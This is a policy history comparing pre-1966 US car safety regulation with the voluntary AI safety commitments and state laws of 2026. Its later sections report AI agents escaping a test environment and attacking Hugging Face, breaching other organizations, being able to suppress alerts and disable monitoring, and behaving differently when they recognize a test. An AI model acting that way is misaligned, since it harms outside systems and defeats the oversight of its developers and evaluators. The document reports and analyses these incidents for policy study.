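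According to Bunch and Kubacki, the industry approved of every standard except the one on wheel nuts. Their account of the industry's views comes from an informal paper by Arch Doty, who had monitored safety standards for the carmakers' association until 1977, so it may understate how hard companies fought at the time. The industry did sue over the original standard for impacts with the car's interior, and the agency abandoned it and worked out a replacement with the companies. For interior impacts, GSA had asked for dashboard padding without any impact test, so regulators had no accepted limit to copy.

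### The steering column

The collapsible steering column is the best case for comparing the explanations because researchers, the industry, GSA and the new federal agency all worked on it within a few years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1959 | General Motors' Saginaw Steering Gear Division begins designing a column that absorbs energy as it shortens |
| 1963 | A Cornell researcher concludes that the deep-dish wheel cannot keep a driver off the hub in a severe crash |
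| 1964 | The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory presents designs of its own |
| January to June 1965 | GSA drafts and issues its first steering standard, for 1967 cars |
| December 1965 | SAE publishes a test of how a column absorbs energy, without a maximum force |
| March to July 1966 | GSA proposes and adopts a revised standard for cars it buys from October 1967 |
| Autumn 1966 | General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors introduce energy-absorbing columns on their 1967 cars |
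| February 1967 | The federal agency adopts GSA's revised limits for all new cars |
| January 1, 1968 | The federal rule takes effect |

Part of the delay was technical. General Motors' first design for a collapsing steering column was an aluminum tube that turned inside out, and it did poorly in tests. The second folded like a paper lantern, but it was too short and resisted unevenly. The third had a jacket of diamond-shaped metal mesh that folded in five places and could shorten by 8.25 inches, three times what a wheel needed to pass the force test in GSA's 1965 draft. A bracket let the driver's body push the column forward but stopped a crumpling front end from pushing it back at him.

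The 1967 models were already in production when Johnson signed the Act in September 1966, so the Act cannot be the reason they had the new steering columns. GSA's list and Ribicoff's hearings of 1965 came early enough to affect a company whose design was nearly ready, but too late for one that was just starting. Six years of research therefore explains why General Motors could introduce the column in 1966, and political pressure probably explains why it did so that year and on every car.

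Ford's cars help separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of a law. Ford faced the same hearings and the same GSA list, but it gave its 1967 cars a padded steering wheel hub instead of a collapsible column. Time's report that almost all 1967 models had the column was therefore an overstatement. Either the hub was enough to meet GSA's 1965 standard or Ford was willing to risk losing sales to the government. In January 1967 Ford told the federal agency that manufacturers could not meet many of the proposed standards in the time allowed, but its 1968 cars had energy-absorbing columns.

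GSA's revised standard and the federal rule both took effect during the 1968 model year, so the dates alone do not show which one Ford was responding to. The federal rule is much more likely, because it covered every car Ford sold, while GSA's standard covered a tiny fraction of them.

The column's later record also shows what regulators lost by borrowing the industry's test. Kahane estimated in 1981 that once every car met the two steering standards, they would prevent 1,300 deaths a year, about 12 percent of the driver deaths that would otherwise occur in frontal crashes. The standards added $10 to the lifetime cost of a car. If makers sold ten million cars a year, that would be $100 million, or roughly $77,000 per death prevented, without counting the 23,000 serious injuries also prevented. Each year of delay would eventually lead to about 1,300 more deaths, because cars built that year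 would never have the columns.

But the columns shortened properly in only about half the crashes in which drivers hit them hard. They tended to jam when the force came at an angle, but SAE's test pushed a dummy torso almost straight along the column. GSA had added a limit on force, which SAE left out, but kept SAE's test method. When the agency proposed in 1970 to raise the test speed from 15 to 20 mph and lower the permitted force, every manufacturer objected, partly because no data justified a change, they said, and the agency dropped the proposal. Poor data and the industry's influence over standards did not prevent a useful rule, but they help explain why it stopped improving.

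### How many lives the standards saved

Kahane later estimated that all vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, with the annual figure rising from 115 to 27,621. The Act can't be credited with the whole total, which counts lives saved by equipment whether or not a law required it, including those of people who wore belts in cars built before 1966.

Seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved, 329,715, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*. Installing belts in cars achieved only part of this. The number of lives they saved rose from 800 to 6,000 a year after many states let police ticket people who were not wearing them. This supports what the National Safety Council told Nader about belt use.

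In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, disputed that safety equipment reduced deaths at all. He argued that people who feel safer drive less carefully, and that the extra crashes and pedestrian deaths cancel out the lives saved inside the car. He projected the death rate from the trends before regulation and found that the actual rate after 1966 was no lower. If he was right, the lack of safety equipment in 1965 mattered far less than its advocates supposed.

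Kahane's steering study cannot settle that question. He compared driver deaths in frontal crashes of 1966 and 1968 cars with passenger deaths, because passengers had no steering wheel in front of them, and with driver deaths in other kinds of crash. Suppose 200 drivers and 100 passengers die in frontal crashes of the older cars, and the new column cuts driver deaths to 176. If drivers then become careless and have 10 percent more crashes of every kind, about 194 drivers and 110 passengers will die. The ratio of driver to passenger deaths will still be 12 percent lower than in the older cars, although total deaths will have risen from 300 to 304.

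Peltzman's critics therefore had to examine his projection. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected that the totals mixed cars that had to meet the standards with motorcycles and trucks that did not. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber showed that reasonable changes to Peltzman's equation changed the result from no effect to lives saved. A result that depends so much on the form of an equation only weakly supports the claim that drivers cancelled the entire benefit.

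The long-run figures also make it hard to believe that more careless driving cancelled all the gains from safer cars. In 1960, 28,183 people died in cars and light trucks over 662 billion miles, or about 4.3 per 100 million miles. By 2012 the rate was about 0.8. Without the lives that Kahane estimates safety technology saved that year, it would have been about 1.9. So crashes that would have killed someone in a car without the technology became less than half as common per mile, even as cars became safer. Better roads, medical care and action against drunk driving could have hidden some careless driving, but there is no sign of an increase large enough to cancel the gains.

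Vehicle regulation can likewise be credited with only part of the fall in the death rate. Safety technology reduced the rate by about 56 percent, and all other factors together reduced it by about as much.

### From rules to recalls

By 1970 a single national agency had legal authority, a research budget and penalties it could impose. If those had been all that was missing before 1966, the agency should have kept requiring better protection. According to Mashaw and Harfst's history of its first fifty years, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, it did so for only a few years.

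Congress expected the agency to make companies develop equipment they would not have developed on their own. But companies could challenge a standard in court before anyone had to comply with it, and the agency lost six of ten such cases between 1968 and 1978. Courts wanted evidence from real traffic that a technology was practical, though the rules were meant to require technology that few cars had.

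One of the losses concerned passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic belts, which protect people without their help. In 1972 a court threw out the test for them but left another option in the rule, a device that kept a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. Carmakers put the device in their 1974 models, but drivers hated it, and Congress banned it in 1974. The same law strengthened recalls by making manufacturers repair defects for free.

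Courts were much more favorable to recalls. The agency had to show only that a part important to safety had failed in more than a trivial number of cars, not that anyone had been hurt. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980. But a recall restores a car to its original design, so it cannot require an airbag in a car designed without one. The condition of the vehicle also accounted for only 130 of 5,471 crashes, or 2.4 percent, in a later federal survey.

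The agency began issuing more rules again around 2000, mostly because Congress ordered it to. Many required equipment that manufacturers were already fitting or planning to fit. The Congressional Research Service reports that electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, became standard equipment on one make in 1998. A federal rule did not require it on every new car until the 2012 model year. The agency also relied more on voluntary agreements with manufacturers and on crash-test ratings for buyers.

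The ratings gave buyers a kind of information they had lacked in 1965, and Mashaw and Harfst think something like a market for safety has since developed. That supports the view that poor data had weakened competition. But they doubt that ratings and agreements can fully replace mandatory standards, and they suggest that deferring to the industry's timetable on airbags may have led to avoidable deaths. Their history also gives reason not to treat the 1966 Act as a complete remedy, because an agency can have the legal power to demand safer cars and still find it too burdensome to use.

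### Where the historians disagree

Joel Eastman, in his 1973 dissertation *Styling vs. Safety*, attributed the failure to the car companies themselves. They built cars to be safe in normal driving and argued that crashes were the driver's fault, which the public and the courts accepted. Bunch and Kubacki drew on his work and concluded that the companies nearly always chose styling over safety when the two conflicted. They added that the companies thought buyers would not pay for safer designs.

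Eastman's account fits the padding that stayed optional, but it does little to explain the steering column, which was mostly hidden. It fits the steering wheel better, since some sporty cars kept a small hard hub and thin metal spokes for their looks after 1968. About a third of the injury reduction that Kahane found came from wheel improvements that the standards did not strictly require, such as padded hubs and stronger spokes.

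John Graham, who re-examined Peltzman's equation, put more weight on the market and on corporate strategy. He argued in his 1989 history that safety had failed to sell and that the 1966 Act was as much a failure by the car companies as a success for consumer advocates. The companies had little presence in Washington and did not know how to respond when safety became a political issue. This helps explain why Congress passed such a strong law so quickly, but it explains less about why states and government buyers had done so little before then.

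Mashaw and Harfst (1990) argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* that the legal culture around the agency, rather than industry pressure, drove it from rules to recalls. In their account, courts and politicians distrusted rules imposed in advance but readily supported action against a product that had already failed. This preference also fits the years before 1966, when the law dealt mainly with drivers who had already caused a crash.

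Mashaw and Harfst may separate the courts from the industry too sharply. Judges ruled on the standards only when somebody sued, and the plaintiffs included car and tire companies. Clarence Ditlow, a safety campaigner, told Congress in 2013 that an industry executive had described tying the agency up in small matters so that it never reached the big ones. This is a secondhand story from an opponent of the industry, but it is consistent with the fierce resistance that Mashaw and Harfst themselves describe.

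Jameson Wetmore and Lee Vinsel shifted attention from who won the disputes over car safety to how people defined the job of making cars safe. For Wetmore, the history of car safety is largely a dispute over how to divide responsibility among drivers, road builders and manufacturers. Seat belts are a good example, because they saved the most lives after manufacturers had to install them and drivers had to wear them. Vinsel studied how standards and tests direct engineers' attention to particular problems. The steering column is an unwelcome example of this, because the test pushed columns nearly straight and so rewarded designs that worked best under that kind of push.

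The main disagreement is about whether better-informed buyers could have replaced a regulator. Graham trusted market pressure, if government used it, more than rules that force new technology. Mashaw and Harfst accept that such pressure now exists but still want rules. The evidence from before 1966 supports Mashaw and Harfst on one point. Most buyers turned down Ford's seat belts in 1956, so information and a low price would not have protected most people soon.

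### Causes and consequences

The five causes reinforced one another. The focus on drivers shaped the police records, and poor records left GSA dependent on the makers' figures. Deference to the states discouraged federal officials from paying for research that would have reduced this dependence.

From 1966 to 1968, crash data remained poor, most standards still came from SAE or GSA, and the agency had hardly begun to test cars. Regulators could work around these problems because the makers now had a legal duty to put the required equipment in every new car, and they did so. The lack of such a duty was therefore the most direct cause of the earlier failure, but Congress had chosen not to impose one. The focus on drivers and deference to the states had both made that choice easier, and neither survived the hearings and the scandal over General Motors' detectives.

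| Explanation | Route it explains best | Strongest evidence against it | Root cause or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented jurisdiction | State laws, because each state would have paid for research that mostly helped people elsewhere | State belt laws changed national production, while GSA did little with undivided authority | A root cause of the missing research, but not of the missing rules |
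| Industry dominance of standards | Voluntary standards, because SAE left it to the makers whether to install a device | Standards based on SAE and GSA texts saved lives once they were compulsory | Mostly a consequence, because no government had enough engineers or data of its own |
| Weak crash data | Government purchasing, because GSA depended on makers' figures | Belts and padding lagged for years after Cornell published its findings | A consequence of the focus on drivers and of small research budgets |
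| Focus on the driver | State laws, because the model codes and programs that states copied dealt mainly with drivers and roads | General Motors' engineers were designing a collapsible column while its president argued for teaching drivers | A root cause, which industry money helped to sustain |
| Lack of enforcement | Voluntary standards, because a maker could ignore them without penalty | Makers improved door latches within a year without any law | The most direct cause, but a consequence of Congress's reluctance to legislate |

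## Voluntary AI safety commitments tested against the same causes

American developers of advanced AI are in much the same legal position as car makers were in 1965, because Congress has set no general safety standards for what they build. They have made public promises instead, and by early December 2026 the main ones were the developers' own safety frameworks, an accord that six companies signed at the White House, and pledges by two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

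### What the companies have promised

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic's policy began as a set of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, the company had to add stricter safeguards. It began using these safeguards in May 2025. They include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

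On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behavior, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

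CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the White House announced on December 3 for some of these commitments. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They will only "aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date.

The pledges to give independent evaluators access to AI companies followed a scandal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised them "employee-like access."

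By October 15, Anthropic had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of Transluce's agreement.

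| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Unintended behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
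| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

### Who sets the thresholds

SAE's committees brought together engineers from rival car makers and their suppliers, and every company could use the same standards. Each AI developer writes its own framework, so it has even more control over its standard than any one car maker had over SAE's.

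Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's experts assess its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. If the company's case rests heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

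The policy requires outside review only when a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the Risk Report leaves out important information. Anthropic judges whether both conditions are met, so the wording of the threshold matters a lot.

Anthropic revised that wording in April and July 2026. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution plausibly doubles the pace of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

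Suppose other sources of progress weakened, so that the yearly gain would fall from ninefold to threefold without AI's help, and AI brought it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row, but the model would not cross the threshold because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. That is sensible, but a company should not be the only judge of a definition that can postpone its own outside review.

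The policy does have some checks that SAE's system lacked. Since April the trust has been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism of it as long as they protect confidential information. METR has reviewed several Risk Reports, although Anthropic said in February that its current models did not require outside review. In 1955, by contrast, the car makers' trade association kept its committee's report on seat belts to itself.

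Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some changes added oversight, such as the trust's new powers. Another allowed the company to give the unredacted Risk Report to as few as 200 employees instead of all regular staff. Frequent revision lets a company correct a bad rule in weeks, which a federal agency could rarely do, but it also means a commitment lasts only as long as the company's leaders and board want to keep it.

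### The pledge to pause

Anthropic originally pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped that pledge in February 2026. The company did not lower its existing safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis. But it turned some of the stronger measures planned for future models, including a high level of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry.

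One reason was that Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

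Anthropic also blamed politics and cost. It wrote that the federal government had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that some future safeguards might be impossible without help from others. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that called the highest level of security for models "currently not possible". Anthropic could have nominally kept its pledge by defining those safeguards loosely, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

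Its broadest argument was that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. Bross of Cornell had made much the same argument about car makers, and it is a good reason not to rely on voluntary commitments. Anthropic accepts much of that conclusion, since it thinks outside bodies should decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

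Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match those measures.

Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from a highly capable model, and one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic has made no firm promise to wait in this situation, because it has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. It says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy does not cover. But pausing here would put it at the greatest competitive disadvantage, and the company with the weakest safeguards would have the most influence over the others. The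 car makers' practice of setting common dates for new equipment had the same weakness.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers think that Anthropic broke its word. The company had always called the policy a living document, and it changed the terms openly before it reached the higher thresholds. That is better than breaking a rule in secret, but the result is much the same for a rival or a member of the public who had relied on the pledge.

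The policy led Anthropic to develop better classifiers, which the company says it could do at reasonable cost. It then dropped the pledge to pause when the next safeguards looked far more expensive or impossible for one company. Voluntary action on cars had a similar limit, which is why door latches came much sooner than seat belts.

### Companies that held back

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a developer will sometimes make a large sacrifice for safety. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had given up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests. In August OpenAI had also announced a two-week pause in some of its training, while Anthropic had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier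 training for several weeks.

No law required any of this. Cancelling a release loses sales and may help competitors, so OpenAI's decision was a bigger sacrifice than fitting a better door latch. But the company made it two months after the Hugging Face attack, when politicians and reporters were watching closely. General Motors recalled 1.5 million cars under similar scrutiny in the spring of 1966. These cases suggest that companies act cautiously after a public scandal, but they are weak evidence about what companies would do without one.

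Withholding a model from release also does not prevent all the harm it can do. OpenAI had never released one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A car with a rigid steering column could not kill a customer before it was sold, but an AI model can damage another company's systems while its developer is still testing it. Anthropic's Risk Reports therefore cover some models that the company uses only internally.

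### What outsiders can measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

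If two models complete nearly all of a test's longest tasks, they will get almost the same score, even if one has a true time horizon of 20 hours and the other 60. A crash laboratory whose cars all pass at 30 mph can run the barrier test at 40, but an AI evaluator has to invent harder tasks and measure how long skilled people take to do them, while developers release new models.

Crash engineers also had research on how much force a body can bear, which let GSA set a limit, in pounds, for the steering wheel's impact on a driver's chest. For most dangers, Anthropic's policy sets no comparable number and instead calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, because the company cannot yet specify which tests would prove it. The policy is therefore not a performance standard in the sense used for cars, and honest experts could disagree about whether a developer had met it.

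AI models, unlike a car's steering column, may behave differently when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI that showed how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. A good test result can therefore mean that a model is safe or that it recognized the test.

Evaluators also got models too late. Until recently, they often tested only the finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that cannot be checked by testing the model alone, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model.

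### What developers let outsiders see

Cornell's researchers could collect crash records from state troopers and doctors without asking a car maker, but nobody outside an AI company can examine a training run without the company's permission. Evaluators working inside a developer could therefore get much better evidence than public tests provide, but the developer would control the terms.

At OpenAI those terms are more restrictive than Altman's phrase suggested. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may interview, and it can withhold information on grounds of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If other employees approach the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained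 in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. METR's assignment is also narrower than the one it proposed.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, and OpenAI is giving outsiders access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. But the four assessors have separate assignments, and even if each does good work, they can all miss a problem that none of them has permission to examine.

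Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo did win the important right to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and to explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know where the gaps are. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

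Earlier assessments had similar weaknesses. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but METR could disclose only the non-public information they approved. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit work on site for six days in total. The three had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

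Evaluators also depend on companies for cooperation and sometimes for money, much as Cornell's crash researchers relied on car makers. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled how to pay for evaluators' work. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators.

In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The public evidence is not enough to tell which side is right. The dispute could still make other employees more cautious about speaking to evaluators.

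### How the public learned of incidents

AI has no equivalent of the police report that followed a serious crash. The public usually learns what a model did in testing when its developer or a victim announces it.

| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | July 11–13, 2026 | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent | June 2026 | OpenAI, after a delay |
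| Breaches of three organizations by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | Anthropic on July 30 |
| OpenAI agents able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Date not given | OpenAI in early October |

The Hugging Face case, in which the victim was an AI company that spotted the intrusion itself, became public within days. OpenAI took longer to notify Australia about the Medicare portal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face case. If that order is right, the public learned of the June breach at least three weeks after it happened. Anthropic's disclosure, which the Anadolu Agency reported in July, came more than three months after the earliest tests involved.

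These intervals do not show how long either company knew about the incidents before disclosing them, because investigations take time. But an outsider could not have counted the incidents in June. The total is also uncertain. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents at OpenAI, but it is not clear how serious the others were or who counted them.

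Data on AI safety are therefore weaker in one important way than the crash data of 1965, which included police records that were poor but kept outside the industry. The best records of what AI models do in development are the developers' own logs. Some states have begun to set rules on reporting incidents, which could change that.

### Misuse, faulty tests or the model

An AI developer could blame harm on people who misuse its models, as car makers blamed drivers, or on a mistake in setting up a test. Either explanation may be true but still leave out how the model's design contributed.

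Much of Anthropic's policy concerns misuse, and its first two thresholds are about people who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The company responds to that risk mainly by changing its product. A classifier that blocks a dangerous request works without the user's cooperation, much like padding on a dashboard, so concern about misuse has produced more protection than the old car safety slogans did.

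The policy also has a threshold for models that might sabotage their developers' work, and several of OpenAI's assessors will study deception and similar behavior. So developers are asking about the design of the product itself, which car makers' committees seldom did. OpenAI's spokesman spoke of "misaligned model activity" after the Hugging Face attack, attributing at least part of the problem to the model.

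Accounts of the 2026 incidents have focused more on the other explanation, a faulty test set-up. Anthropic said its models had breached the three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. The developers have a good case here, because testing whether a model can hack requires letting it try, and proper isolation would have kept the attack away from real companies. Engineers can also fix a flaw in a test environment much faster than they can retrain a model.

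A gap in the test environment explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked somebody. Suppose a test environment has a gap in 1 run out of 100, and a model attacks an outside system through the gap in 20 percent of those runs. In 10,000 runs there would be 20 attacks. Closing half the gaps would prevent 10 of them, and so would making the model half as likely to exploit a gap. The same arithmetic applied to car safety, which is why driver error was a poor reason to neglect the car's design.

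The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Attorney General Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that he appeared to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. If the problem is that common, one company's careless test set-up does not fully explain it, which is an argument for common rules.

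### What follows a broken promise

A developer that breaks its own framework faces no automatic consequence. Anthropic's employees can report a suspected violation anonymously, and the company must investigate and update its board every quarter. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. These checks are useful if a company wants to keep its word, but they give no outsider the power to stop a release.

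The White House accord is no stronger. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties, no government agency to supervise it and no technical standard for an auditor to apply. It resembles the self-policing plan that car makers proposed to the Senate in 1966. It could be better than that plan if its auditors publish their findings, but it does not specify what they must test.

OpenAI has so far faced only criticism for giving evaluators less access than Altman had promised. Its announcement of the agreements linked them to the accord, which calls for less than Altman's pledge, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the program may well satisfy the accord but does not meet the pledge.

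Consumer-protection law can penalize companies that break voluntary promises. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises safeguards it does not have may be deceiving its customers. Car makers said nothing about the safety of their steering columns, so nobody could have accused them of breaking a promise about it.

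California has gone further by suing OpenAI. Bonta alleges that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, and he calls its promises about safety and security deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The financial penalty is $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

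If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, half the maximum fine that the 1966 Act set for a related series of violations. That amount would be negligible for OpenAI. If the court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. A court order to change how the company tests its models could matter more than either penalty, just as the power to stop sales mattered more to car makers than the fine.

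Deception law has a serious drawback as a safety rule, because it works best against companies that have made specific promises. A developer that publishes only goals, or nothing, is harder for prosecutors to accuse of deception than one that publishes a firm commitment. Anthropic now describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals instead of hard commitments. It gave other reasons for the change, but lawyers at any developer could see that goals carry less legal risk.

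The public-nuisance claim does not have this weakness, since it concerns the danger to the public and not what the company said about it. But a court would have to decide after the harm had occurred what safeguards were adequate, without a technical standard to consult. The suit was less than three weeks old when the White House met the accord's signatories in December, so it is too early to know whether either claim will succeed.

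### Acting before the harm

Rigid steering columns were already killing people in 1965, so nobody had to predict that they would. AI models have already broken into companies' systems, but the worst harms described in the safety frameworks have not happened. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, for example, concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. A government that waited for casualty figures, as officials waited for better crash records, might not act until after such an event.

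Acting early is also risky, because a rule based on a wrong prediction could impose costs without making anyone safer. The first federal car standards drew on tested specifications from SAE and GSA. An AI law written today would have fewer such specifications to draw on, so it might do better to require access, records and honest reporting than to set a numerical limit.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, Reuters reported, and Anthropic says it is still convinced that government engagement is necessary. By the 1966 House hearings, car makers were also asking for mandatory standards, but they wanted the underfunded VESC to have a major role. A company's support for regulation therefore means little until it is clear whether the regulator could overrule the company.

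The federal government has shown little interest in becoming that regulator. Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and the interagency group he created in October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). California and New York have already passed laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

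## State AI laws and government purchasing of AI

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and can fine those that don't. The laws make a company's promises legally binding but let the company decide how much to promise.

### What the laws require

California acted first, in September 2025. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to large developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

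A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of models it uses only internally. The company must publish and explain any material change to the framework within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore still have dropped its pledge to pause, as long as it published its reasons.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat most of California's text word for word.

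| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a risk summary with each new model | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
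| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Reports on risks from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
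| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

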